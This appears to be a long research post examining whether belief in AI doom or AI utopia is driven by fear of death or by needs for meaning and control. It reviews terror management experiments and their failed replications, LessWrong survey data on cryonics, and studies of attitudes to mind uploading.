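Farias and colleagues' second experiment on belief in science, in which people wrote about either their own death or dental pain, followed the usual design. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the full procedure. Participants first fill in personality questionnaires, and the researchers then randomly assign them a writing task. One group describes the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and what they think will happen to them as they die. The control group answers the same two questions about something else, typically dental pain. Because dental pain is also unpleasant, a difference between the groups can't be due merely to thinking about something unpleasant.

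Participants then spend a few minutes on another task, such as filling in a mood questionnaire or reading a short passage and guessing whether a man or a woman wrote it. This delay is necessary because, according to the theory, people who are consciously thinking about death use "proximal" defences, such as distracting themselves or deciding that they are in good health. "Distal" defences take over once people have pushed death out of mind but can still easily bring it back. These defences are attachments to worldview and self-esteem, which may have no obvious connection with dying.

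Finally, the researchers measure how strongly people defend their worldview. In the classic version, Americans read an essay criticising the United States, supposedly by an immigrant, and rate its author on a seven-point scale. Those who wrote about death should give lower ratings. In another version, participants set bail of up to $1,000 for a fictional prostitute, and those who wrote about death should set it higher.

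A researcher studying belief in AI doom could replace the essay with a question about p(doom) and keep the rest of this design. But a question about human extinction would remind the control group of death too. According to the theory, that reminder would come too late to trigger distal defences but could trigger proximal ones, so both groups might understate the danger.

### Threat or comfort

Before running such an experiment, the researcher would have to predict the direction of the effect, which terror management theory does not make obvious.

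A belief can protect against the fear of death only if it offers some permanence, and belief in AI doom takes permanence away. A healthy thirty-year-old has a few per cent chance of dying by fifty. Someone that age who becomes convinced that AI has an even chance of killing everyone within twenty years also raises their estimate of their own chance of dying by then to more than half.

Extinction would also destroy symbolic immortality. Other physicists can read a physicist's papers after she dies, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to read them or to walk in a park named after someone's family. Only literal immortality would survive, which fits Lifshin's finding that people who firmly believe in an immortal soul are more able to accept end-of-the-world scenarios. Few LessWrong users hold that belief.

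On this reading, fear of death should make people less likely to believe in AI doom. Someone who has just thought about death might deny that AI is dangerous, much as people in other experiments denied being vulnerable to health risks. A little later, they might cling to a worldview in which their country and their grandchildren have a future. Critics who use psychology to explain away belief in AI risk seldom consider that it could explain away disbelief equally well.

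A defender of the death-anxiety explanation can reasonably reply that the comfort comes from working to prevent extinction, not from predicting it. Helping to prevent human extinction would benefit everyone who lives afterwards, and it is hard to think of a bigger legacy. A community that admires this work also gives its members standards to live up to, and in this theory self-esteem comes from meeting such standards. The work matters only if the danger is real, so people who need that comfort or self-esteem have a motive to believe in the danger.

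This reply seems most plausible for atheists, who have to rely on symbolic immortality. Soenke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which atheists reported less meaning in life after a reminder of death, while Christians did not. An atheist who feels that loss might well want a cause, but the experiment did not test whether anyone went on to adopt one, such as preventing AI doom.

The two readings predict different things, as long as someone writes the predictions down first.

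| Test | If the belief is mainly a threat | If the mission protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Remind members of the public of death, then ask for p(doom) | p(doom) falls | Little change, because few of them have a mission |
| Remind people who work on AI risk of death | p(doom) falls | Commitment to the work rises, and p(doom) may rise too |
| Persuade people that extinction is likely | They think more about death | They think more about death, unless they also see a way to help |
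| Convince people who work on AI risk that there was never any danger | They feel relieved | They lose a source of self-esteem and think more about death |

The last test best distinguishes the two readings, because news that humanity is safe should disturb people who depend on the mission. It would be hard to run because anyone who works on AI risk has heard many arguments that there is no danger.

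The mortality salience hypothesis also does not explain why people come to believe in AI doom, because it is about worldviews they already have. A reminder of death should make a committed LessWrong user more attached to the forum's outlook and a committed sceptic more attached to scepticism. That might explain why the two sides find it hard to persuade each other.

### When every result fits

Suppose researchers remind people of death and then measure their average p(doom). If it rises, a defender of the theory can say that the mission of preventing doom protects people from their fear of death. If it falls, the defender can say that people are denying a threat, and if it stays the same, that the delay between the reminder and the measurement was too short. Each explanation might be true, but choosing one after seeing the result does not test the theory.

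A result supports a theory only if the result is more likely under the theory than it would otherwise be. If the theory is equally compatible with a rise or a fall in average p(doom), it gives each a probability of 50%. Someone who had never heard of the theory, and assumed only that the average would move, would give the same probabilities. The ratio of the two probabilities for a rise is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so a rise in p(doom) is no reason to become more or less confident in the theory.

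In their own experiment, Soenke and colleagues reminded 222 American atheists of either death or dental pain, told them either that atheism is common or that it is rare, and then measured how meaningful they found their lives. They derived two opposite predictions from terror management theory. Learning that many others share one's atheism might provide support and so protect meaning against thoughts of death, or it might make things worse, because atheism rejects one worldview without putting another in its place. The results supported the second prediction, as thinking about death reduced meaning among those who had read that atheism is common.

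The researchers published both predictions and the reasoning behind each, so the experiment could help decide between two views of atheism. But either outcome would have been consistent with terror management theory, so the experiment was a weak test of the theory itself.

A theory that allows for different reactions is still testable if researchers measure beforehand the factor that is supposed to determine which one occurs. *To Protect or to Kill?* does this for attitudes to animals, where the effect of a death reminder depends on how much people's self-worth rests on caring for the environment. An equivalent AI study would ask people how much of their self-worth comes from working on AI risk, and predict that a death reminder raises p(doom) only among those who score high.

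### Do reminders of death change beliefs at all?

All this assumes that the method works, and for a long time psychologists had good reason to think it did. According to Treger and colleagues, Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of r = 0.35. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between the people who thought about death and the control group, which is a large effect for a few minutes of writing.

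However, the average experiment had only 87 participants. With two equal groups, a sample that small produces a statistically significant result only if the groups differ by more than about 0.43 standard deviations. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the published average will be above 0.43 even when the true effect is far smaller.

In *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature*, Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019) concluded from the distribution of significant p-values that the literature contains evidence of an effect, but a much weaker one than psychologists had believed. When there is no real effect, p-values just below 0.05 are as common as much smaller ones, whereas a real effect produces more of the small ones.

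Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) is more pessimistic. It estimates that only 14% of all tests in this field, including unpublished ones, would be significant. In the worst case, about 90.5 of every 100 tests looked for effects that don't exist, and about 5% of those, or 4.5, would be significant by chance. Up to 32% of the 14 significant results could therefore be false positives. Because the 14% estimate is uncertain, that share could be as high as 71%, and nobody can tell which published findings are false.

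In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues pooled 64 results on a narrower question, whether a reminder of death makes people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. They found an effect of g = 0.34, where g is the difference between groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. They also found signs of publication bias or flexible choice of analyses by researchers.

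*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of terror management research so far, covering between 643 and 825 studies. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that the review may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory. A review seems unlikely to settle the matter, because every correction for publication bias depends on guesses about what researchers left unpublished. New experiments with a plan fixed in advance don't depend on such guesses.

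The best-known replication is *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues, which repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues in 21 labs with more than 2,000 participants. The original researchers helped some of the labs but not others. The average effect was g = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the average effect in the 2010 meta-analysis.

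Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, replied in 2020 with Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger. They objected that Klein and colleagues had not followed their own preregistered plan, and warned that this could hide a real effect. The objection is reasonable, since such a plan is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis afterwards. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalysed the data many times, varying the set of studies and the starting assumptions about the size of the effect. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*.

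Other replications have also failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* found that reminders of death had no effect on national patriotism among 101 Norwegians in a laboratory or 784 Americans online.

Treger and colleagues reported five more failures in 2023, with samples of between 103 and 230 Americans. They had wanted to extend the theory, not challenge it, but could not reproduce its basic effect. In one study, people who wrote about death liked the author of the anti-American essay more than the control group did (4.14 against 3.60, p = 0.009), the opposite of what the theory predicts. The average effect was close to zero across 1,255 pooled responses from all five studies (p = 0.62) and across the 651 ratings of the anti-American essay (p = 0.74). Another null result from the same year, in *Subliminal mortality salience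 does not increase physical strength output*, matters less here because muscular strength has little to do with beliefs.

Treger and colleagues consider several ways the theory could be right even though they didn't find the effect. Online participants may hurry, or think about death with too little emotion for the effect to appear. Researchers can't control how long the delay lasts when people take part at home. The effect may also be stronger in students, and weaker or even reversed in older people. Some of this could be right, but about 63% of the people in their fifth study took part in a laboratory and 85% were undergraduates, and the effect was missing there too. Treger and colleagues still think the theory has too much evidence behind it to dismiss.

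Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, may have run the most informative test, because they examined an earlier step, whether writing about death makes people think about death afterwards. In 22 labs, 3,447 students completed word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Out of six fragments with a possible death-related answer, students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more in that way than those who had written about dental pain (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29).

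So the writing task does work slightly. People who did the word task after a delay produced 0.2 fewer death-related words than people who did it immediately. According to the theory, they should have produced more, because people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts come back later. Rife and colleagues point out that the result looks like ordinary priming, in which thinking about any subject makes related words come to mind for a short time. They also suggest that the task may be too weak to change anyone's worldview, even if the theory is correct.

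That last possibility is a fair defence. Writing two paragraphs about death is very different from losing a parent or lying awake at forty worrying about dying, and a lifelong fear of death could shape what people believe without showing up in a ten-minute experiment. But in that case the experiments don't support the claim either, and they were the main reason for taking it seriously. Farias and colleagues' and Rutjens and colleagues' findings on belief in science and progress come from the same kind of experiment. Farias and colleagues' result is based on only 60 participants, so it needs to be repeated before anyone builds on it.

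### Extinction as a reminder of death

Besides the usual topics, one of Treger and colleagues' studies had 47 people write about all human life suddenly ending, which is unusually close to AI doom. The researchers expected this to make people defend their worldview as much as thinking about their own death does.

In the main comparison, people who wrote about the end of humanity did not judge the anti-American author differently from people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. In a further analysis that included age, they judged the author more harshly than people who wrote about their own death (p = 0.045). This may mean that extinction is more threatening than one's own death, but the analysis as a whole was not significant (p = 0.13). With 47 people in one group and 41 in the dental-pain group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of at least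 about 0.6 standard deviations. It is therefore weak evidence about whether people find extinction threatening, and it did not measure whether anyone thought extinction was likely.

Leung, Chew and Caltabiano (2024), in *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?*, studied another mass catastrophe. Their first study, with 203 people, found no significant effect of a standard death reminder on death-related word completions. In the second, with 163 people and a more sensitive measure, participants recognised words about death faster after thinking about a pandemic than after the standard reminder or thinking about dental pain. They also recognised positive words faster, so they may just have been more alert. Unlike human extinction, a pandemic also leaves survivors, who preserve most of what makes symbolic immortality possible.

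### Death anxiety and fear of AI

Even if experiments can't settle whether fear of death causes belief in AI doom, surveys might show whether people who fear death more also fear AI more. *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety* (Ermut, 2024), a master's thesis, comes closest to testing this. Ermut recruited 323 Turkish adults through social media and gave them one questionnaire on AI anxiety and another on existential concerns (death, meaninglessness and loneliness).

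People who worried more about death and meaning tended to be slightly more anxious about AI. The correlation was weak (r = 0.23), with existential concern accounting for about 5% of the variation in AI anxiety. Existential concern had no detectable link with general attitudes to AI (r = 0.02).

Only five of the 22 items on existential concern belong to the death anxiety subscale, and Ermut does not report a separate correlation for it. The AI questionnaire covers worries such as having to learn about AI and losing jobs to it, so it measures anxiety about AI, not belief in AI doom. Some people are also more anxious than others in general. If a general tendency to worry correlated at 0.48 with each questionnaire, it would produce the whole association (0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23) even if fear of death had no effect on fear of AI.

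Even a strong correlation between fear of death and belief in AI doom would not show which causes the other. Someone who concludes that AI may kill them within twenty years has a new reason to be anxious about death.

Research on who fears death gives little support to the idea that this fear causes belief in AI doom. *The religious correlates of death anxiety* (2018), a review of earlier studies, found that more religious people tend to fear death slightly less, though results varied widely between studies. But of the 11 studies that tested for a curved relationship, 10 found some evidence that moderately religious people fear death most, and that both the devout and the firmly nonreligious fear it less. If that pattern holds, the convinced atheists who make up most of LessWrong should be among the people who fear death least.

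Age differences don't fit the fear-of-death explanation well either. Older people have more reason to think about death, yet Rethink Priorities found them less likely to expect extinction from AI. This is weak evidence, because older people may have accepted death and may also have heard fewer of the arguments about AI.

A direct experiment would be cheap by the standards of AI research, but it would need many more participants than the classic studies. If a death reminder changed p(doom) by 0.75 standard deviations, about 60 participants would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. In 2024, LessWrong users' estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. If p(doom) had a similar spread, two paragraphs about dying would have to move the average by 23 points, which is hard to believe. The effect of 0.07 standard deviations that Klein and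 colleagues found would move the average by about two points, and the experiment would need roughly 6,400 people for the same chance of detecting it.

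## Belief in AI utopia and the wish to escape death

Fear of death explains belief in AI utopia more easily than belief in AI doom, because a utopia would remove the threat of death through technologies that offer literal immortality. Indefinite life extension would use medical treatment to hold off ageing for as long as a person wants to live. Mind uploading would digitally copy a person's brain and mind, which could in theory let them live forever in a computer. Cryonics freezes people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Nobody knows how to make any of these work, but a superintelligence might find out.

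Terror management theory therefore makes a clearer prediction about utopia than about doom. It predicts that reminders of death will make people keener on these technologies, especially people who don't expect an afterlife. However, Treger and colleagues, among others, have failed to reproduce the theory's basic effect.

One of Lifshin's experiments on end-of-the-world scenarios suggests that doom has no such appeal. According to PsyPost, 80 people took part, and some first filled in a questionnaire that brought symbolic immortality to mind. Among firm believers in a soul, those who had filled it in were less likely to agree with an article about the end of the world. Perhaps the questionnaire reminded them of a legacy they didn't want to lose, which a utopia would leave intact.

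The idea that technological immortality works like salvation comes from scholars of religion. Robert Geraci compares predictions about AI with early Christian hopes that God would overthrow the oppressors, make a perfect new world and resurrect the righteous in glorified bodies. In the predictions about AI, evolution or technological progress takes God's role. The anthropologist Beth Singler contrasts "existential hope", which she observed at a small transhumanist conference in Britain, with "existential despair", which she found on LessWrong in reactions to Roko's Basilisk. She sees anxiety behind both. Their work is a source of the hypothesis, but it is not evidence that fear of death led anyone to believe in AI utopia.

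### Life extension in place of an afterlife

Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, tested whether a medical route to immortality could replace a religious one. They used death reminders and an essay arguing that indefinite life extension is plausible. Among less religious participants, a death reminder or the essay lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension. The fall in afterlife belief statistically accounted for the rise in support.

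This is close to what the substitution hypothesis predicts, since hope in technology rose as hope in an afterlife fell. But both changes came after the reminder or the essay, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other. An essay about medical progress could make people think more scientifically, which might lower belief in an afterlife and independently raise support for life extension. The essay could also have persuaded people that life extension is a good idea.

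The effect of the death reminder is harder to interpret. It weakened less religious people's hope of an afterlife, but if they were looking for comfort, it should have strengthened whatever hope they had. A defender of the theory can reply that they were defending a secular worldview by rejecting the afterlife. That may be right, but then their greater support for life extension may also have been loyalty to science, like the stronger belief in science that Farias and colleagues found after a death reminder, and need not involve any hope of living for ever.

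Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation*, came closer to testing whether the prospect of life extension brings relief. They gave 360 atheists material about either an afterlife or medical life extension, chosen at random, and then randomly assigned them to think about either death or another topic. They then measured how strongly the atheists defended their secular worldview. Thinking about death made the atheists defend it more strongly if they had been given the afterlife material, but not if they had been given the life extension material.

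According to the theory, the atheists had less need to defend their worldview because medicine had already offered them a way out of death. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, later described the result as a reduction in atheists' fear of death. That goes too far, because the study measured defence of a worldview, and the link between that defence and fear comes from the theory. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 90 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. The death reminder in Klein and colleagues' replication had a much smaller effect, 0.07.

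There may be a similar trade-off between believing in an afterlife and seeking a legacy. A researcher named Scott told PsyPost, in *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife*, that people who believe in an afterlife seem less motivated to seek symbolic immortality through secular achievements, perhaps because they "already feel like they have all the immortality they need". Scott's other explanation was that many religions teach that earthly pursuits conflict with a religious life. Likewise, religious people may not need life extension, or their religion may have taught them to disapprove of it.

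Gender also complicates these comparisons. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*, by Lifshin and colleagues, reports four studies with 5,000 undergraduates, in which men supported life extension more than women did and women believed more in an afterlife. Religiosity and attitudes to science explained some of the gap in support, according to PsyPost's *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women* (2020). So in any mixed group, people who believe less in an afterlife will tend to support life extension more, partly because more of them are men. The communities that take AI utopia most seriously also contain few women.

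### Who approves of uploading a mind?

Mind uploading is closer than medicine to belief in AI utopia, because the person would end up living inside a machine. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people. Participants read a story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his brain cells one at a time and copy each cell's function to a computer. His body then collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated how acceptable his actions were, using statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

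| Participants | Interest in science fiction | Religiosity | Fear of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans | More approval | Less approval | Not measured |
| 160 Finns | More approval | No clear link after controlling for moral values | Not measured |
| 221 Finns | More approval | Not in the published model | More approval, but no clear link after controlling for disgust |
| 303 Finnish students | More approval | Not measured | Not measured |

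Fear of death appears in only one of the four studies. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety was associated with 0.15 points more approval (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.29). At face value, that is a difference of 0.9 points between people with the lowest and highest possible anxiety scores, which is not trivial. But the coefficient fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant once the model included how easily people feel disgust. In that model, each extra point of interest in science fiction was associated with 0.29 points more approval.

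People who have read about uploading in dozens of novels may find it less shocking, which could explain the science fiction result without fear of death. Interest in science fiction predicted approval even when the model held death anxiety constant, which suggests that the link isn't just due to people who fear death looking for hope in science fiction.

Laakasuo and colleagues also explored whether rationality matters, because some visible advocates of uploading belong to the rationalist community LessWrong. In the American sample, people who enjoy analytical thinking condemned the scientist less. The link disappeared after the researchers controlled for concern with moral purity, so a weaker sense that some acts are degrading may explain it better than enjoyment of analytical thinking does.

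Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide approved more of mind uploading, and infer that people regard it as extending life. But they also write that high scores on their suicide scale mean accepting suicide. If that is correct, people who accept suicide approved more, perhaps because they think people may do what they like with their own bodies. The result would then not support the idea that people favor uploading because they hope to live longer.

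In 2023 Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues used a version of the same story, based on Yudkowsky's work, to study beliefs about the afterlife. In an online survey, they asked 1,007 people what happens to the conscious personality at death.

| Belief about death | People | Average approval of uploading (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The personality ends | 298 | 4.58 |
| Completely uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
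| The personality survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

People who believe in an afterlife and people who don't differ by 0.67 points, which is a little under half a standard deviation as estimated from the published margins of error. The difference is larger than most of the associations between religiosity and fear of AI, and it is in the direction that the substitution hypothesis predicts. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs to be replicated. Even those who expected nothing after death averaged only slightly above the midpoint of 4, which is closer to tolerance than to a strong wish.

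People who felt that their lives matter in the grand scheme of things also approved less of uploading (r = −0.19), whatever they believed about an afterlife. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues suggest that these people may already expect to leave a legacy and so have less use for technological immortality. They also consider that such people may regard the body as sacred, an explanation that doesn't depend on fear of death.

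Moral approval of uploading is also a poor measure of longing for it. The 2023 paper points out that most people don't need glasses, yet they don't condemn people who wear them. Similarly, a believer who expects heaven has no need to be uploaded, but that is no reason to call uploading wrong. The paper therefore suggests that disapproval more likely comes from other religious views, such as the condemnation of suicide or the feeling that only God may decide how long people live. If so, much of the gap in approval comes from religious objections rather than an unmet need.

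Other predictors fit neither explanation. Laakasuo's team has repeatedly found that people who are more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemn uploading more. Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), that he "cannot make heads or tails" of this result, and that nobody has found a single explanation for attitudes to uploading.

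### Wanting a longer life and expecting one

Most of these findings concern support or approval, but AI utopianism is a belief about what will happen. Someone with a bad heart has good reason to want research on heart disease, and nobody would call that a substitute for religion. The claim that AI utopianism meets a psychological need becomes interesting only if the wish to escape death makes people more confident than the evidence justifies that a cure for ageing is coming.

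*Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* cites a study in which people with a strong fear of death wanted to live longer than they expected to. But the paper suggests that only a minority may want to overcome death completely, and that others respond to the fear by hoping for an unusually long but realistic life. A more modest hope like this, such as living to 100, doesn't depend on superintelligence.

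*The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* bears more directly on belief. It compared committed supporters of life extension with students and online workers. The supporters felt more continuity with their extremely distant future selves and more positive about being those selves. Across participants, those who thought life extension more feasible also rated it more positively. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, because it leads people to expect what they want.

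The influence could also run the other way, because people who are sure they must die have a motive to decide that death is natural and that living for ever would be tedious. The correlation between thinking it feasible to live for ever and liking the idea doesn't show whether supporters or sceptics are fooling themselves, if either group is.

Researchers could separate the wish from the belief by asking people how likely they think it is that medicine will have stopped ageing by 2060, and how much they would like that to happen. If fear of death raised only the second answer, it would explain people's hopes but not their forecasts.

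### Cryonics on LessWrong

Most respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey were atheists. Of the 526 who answered a question on cryonics, 4.6% (24 people) had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Another 21.5% said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it, and 7.6% said they would like to but couldn't where they lived. About a third were still considering it, and 28.9% didn't want it.

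So about one respondent in three had signed up for cryonics or wanted to, which is presumably many times the figure for the general public. This fits the idea that people who don't believe in an afterlife look for another way to survive. But for each respondent who had signed up, nearly five wanted to and hadn't got around to it. This suggests that most people attracted to cryonics don't feel a pressing need for it, though it isn't decisive, since many people who worry about dying never make a will.

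The respondents' median estimate of the probability that cryonics works was 10%, and a quarter of them said 3% or less. A Christian who gave heaven a probability of 10% would probably count as a doubter. If respondents had talked themselves into cryonics for comfort, such low estimates would be surprising. Signing up at those odds looks more like trying an experimental cancer drug, where the patient badly wants to live but doesn't expect the drug to work.

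A defender of the comfort explanation could reply that young respondents may be relying on something other than cryonics. The median respondent was 29 and expected the singularity in 2040, when they would be in their mid-forties. Respondents also gave a median probability of 20% to "anti-agathics", a science-fiction term for anti-ageing treatments. People who think they may live to see such treatments have less need to be frozen. This reply is reasonable, although 20% is well short of a firm hope.

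Neither the sign-ups nor the probabilities show how much respondents fear death, or whether signing up made anyone feel better. People who want cryonics but can't get it would be a useful comparison group, because they seem to want the same thing as those who signed up and differ from them partly in where they happen to live. If having a contract brings relief, those who can't get one should fear death more than those who have one. But in 2023 only 40 respondents wanted cryonics and couldn't get it, and 24 had signed up, so the survey could reliably have detected only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

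### Expecting both doom and utopia

Singler uses LessWrong as her example of despair, but the cryonics answers show that many of its users also hope to escape death. If Brennan is right that many safety advocates expect AI to bring either extinction or immortality, the same person may often feel both hope and despair. To confirm this, a researcher would need each person's probabilities for both outcomes, rather than percentages for the whole forum.

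Belief that AI will become very powerful would by itself link belief in doom to belief in utopia. Someone who thinks AI will remain a useful office tool gives both a low probability, while someone who thinks it will far surpass humans has to take both seriously. Suppose a population consists of equal numbers of four kinds of people, and that very powerful AI can lead only to doom or to utopia.

| Person | Chance of very powerful AI | Chance of doom if it arrives | Overall chance of doom | Overall chance of utopia |
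|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sceptic | 10% | 30% | 3% | 7% |
| Gloomy sceptic | 10% | 70% | 7% | 3% |
| Cheerful believer in powerful AI | 90% | 30% | 27% | 63% |
| Gloomy believer in powerful AI | 90% | 70% | 63% | 27% |

Across all four, the correlation between the probabilities given to doom and to utopia is about 0.42, even though none of them is looking for comfort. Among the two kinds of believers in powerful AI, however, a higher probability of doom always goes with a lower probability of utopia. A survey of the general public could therefore find a positive correlation while a survey of AI researchers found a negative one, and both results would be consistent with differences of opinion about technology.

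The wording of the questions also matters. If the 10% for cryonics is the chance of revival provided that civilisation survives, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% is implying a 5% chance of revival overall. If respondents have already allowed for catastrophes, the overall chance is 10%. An analyst who mixed up the two kinds of answer could create or hide a link between belief in doom and belief in utopia.

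If belief in AI substitutes for religion, the correlation between expecting utopia and expecting doom could be higher or lower as a result. If only the prospect of utopia comforts people, those who need comfort should think utopia more likely and doom less likely, which would lower the correlation. If a mission to prevent doom also comforts them, they may think both more likely, which would raise it. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether these beliefs come from unmet needs or just from thinking that AI will be powerful.

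A better survey would first ask how likely AI is to surpass humans at nearly everything this century, and then how likely it would be to free people from ageing and disease if it did. If hope for utopia simply follows from belief in powerful AI, fear of death should make no difference to the second answer. But if utopia is a substitute for heaven, people who fear death and expect no afterlife should be more hopeful on the second question than others who know as much about AI and gave the same first answer.

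News about AI would provide another test. If progress stalled for ten years, people who simply believe in powerful AI should lower their estimates of doom and utopia together. People who need the utopia should gladly stop believing in doom but be much slower to give up the hope of living forever.

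## Whether the belief meets needs for meaning, control and belonging

A belief that offers no escape from death might still make believers' lives better. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an important cause to work for, an explanation of where the world is heading, and perhaps some friends who worry about the same thing. A person could get any one of these benefits without the others.

| Need | How AI doom belief could meet it | What researchers should observe if it does |
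|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Helping to prevent extinction makes a person's life matter | People who lack meaning are more likely to take up the belief, and find more meaning afterwards |
| Control | One account of the future replaces confusion | People believe more after losing control, and then feel more in control |
| Belonging | People who share the belief become friends and colleagues | Lonely people are more likely to take up the belief, and feel less lonely afterwards |

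Belief in an AI utopia could meet the same needs, since people can also devote themselves to bringing one about. But it might provide less meaning, because a machine that does everything better than people could leave them with little to contribute.

### Searching for meaning and having it

The standard measure is the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which the psychologist Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006. People rate its ten statements from 1 to 7. Five measure the presence of meaning, which is how far people feel that their life already has a meaning or purpose, and five measure the search for it. The two scores can vary independently, so someone who isn't searching for meaning may already have plenty of it, or may have little and not care.

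The need claim is about people's scores before they come to believe in AI doom, and the satisfaction claim is about how those scores change afterwards. Suppose one person starts with 6 for search and 2 for presence, and another with 2 for search and 6 for presence. Both are convinced by the arguments about AI and change careers, and two years later both score 2 for search and 6 for presence. The belief, or the new job, may have met a need for the first person but not for the second, and researchers who surveyed them only then could not tell them apart.

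First-person accounts suggest that concern about existential risk can bring a sense of purpose. In a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises on high-impact careers, the host Luisa Rodriguez said she felt a "high" when she first became convinced that the risks were real. She felt she had learned something important and could work on a problem few people took seriously. She also found the ideas interesting in themselves, "almost like a good sci-fi novel". Therapists who treat people working on these risks told her that this reaction is fairly common.

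Her guest, Clearer Thinking founder Spencer Greenberg, finds the appeal unsurprising because people are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, which can give them meaning and connect them to a community. Later in the interview, Rodriguez admits to "a bit of a saviour complex" and suspects that some of her guilt about resting comes from thinking she may be one of the few people who can make a difference.

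This is close to what the critics describe, and to her credit she talks about it openly. But she describes a feeling that came after she was convinced, and doesn't mention lacking meaning before. Anyone who discovered a serious and neglected problem might feel important for a while, and that feeling wouldn't make the problem less real. A doctor, for example, may be thrilled to notice the first cases of a new disease.

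The feeling of purpose comes from believing that the risk can be reduced, rather than from expecting doom as such. Rodriguez was excited about problems that "plausibly could get a lot better". She tells herself that she can't help if humanity is doomed from the start, or if there was never any danger, so she concentrates on futures where effort makes a difference. Suppose two people put the chance of extinction at 60%. One thinks nobody can change that, and the other thinks good work over the next few years could bring it down to 30%. Only the second has a mission, so researchers who want to know whether the belief provides meaning should ask people how far they think the risk can be reduced, as well as how high they think it is.

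LessWrong's 2023 survey included a joke question about whether respondents' lives contained the right number of mysterious old wizards hinting at perilous quests. Of the 434 who answered, 74% wanted more. This is weak evidence about why people believe in AI risk, because people who have never heard of it might well give the same answer.

### Control and an ordered story

The idea of compensatory control, which Rutjens and colleagues applied to belief in progress, comes from the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues. They thought belief in God could make up for a lack of control. Typical experiments ask people to recall a situation they could not control and then rate their beliefs.

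Kay and colleagues found that threatening people's sense of control increased their belief in God only when the researchers described God as controlling events, not when they described God as a creator. If the threat had simply made people more religious, belief should have increased under both descriptions. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* describes this result and applies the same reasoning to conspiracy theories. It proposes that a theory in which somebody secretly runs things should restore a sense of order better than one in which nobody does.

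By that logic, belief in AI doom poorly suits someone who wants the world to be under control, because in the usual story companies race to build something no one can control. Belief in an AI utopia fits the theory much better, since a wise superintelligence that manages the world would play much the same role as a controlling God. Some versions of the doom story do blame a few reckless executives, which gives believers an identifiable enemy.

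A defender of the control explanation could reply that a bleak but orderly story is still better than confusion. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* offers some support. It reports that people believed more in precognition, the supposed ability to foresee the future, after losing control, and that the belief made them feel more in control. The researchers tested whether the belief helped as well as whether people adopted it, which most studies of substitute beliefs have not done. A detailed forecast of how AI will develop also makes the future seem knowable. But foreseeing human extinction may give people less sense of control than foreseeing an accident, because they may have no way to avoid it.

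The larger problem is that Kay and colleagues' main result has not held up well. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a preregistered replication by Hoogeveen and colleagues, which found no evidence that a loss of control increases belief in a controlling God. Americans who generally felt less control over their lives did believe more in such a God, but Dutch participants showed no such link. The American correlation could mean that a lack of control leads people to God, or that people who believe God runs everything feel less in charge themselves.

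*What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reports that other replications have also failed. Van Elk and Lodder ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to see agents at work, and found none of the predicted effects. A meta-analysis by Stojanov and Halberstadt found that threats to control had only a small, non-significant effect on belief in conspiracy theories.

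Most of these replications changed either how they threatened control or which belief they measured, so a defender can say that they tested something slightly different. Hoogeveen and colleagues' study is harder to dismiss because it followed the original more closely. The failures also make Rutjens and colleagues' small experiments on progress less convincing, since those also asked people to recall lacking control. It would be rash to assume that the effect is strong for beliefs about AI.

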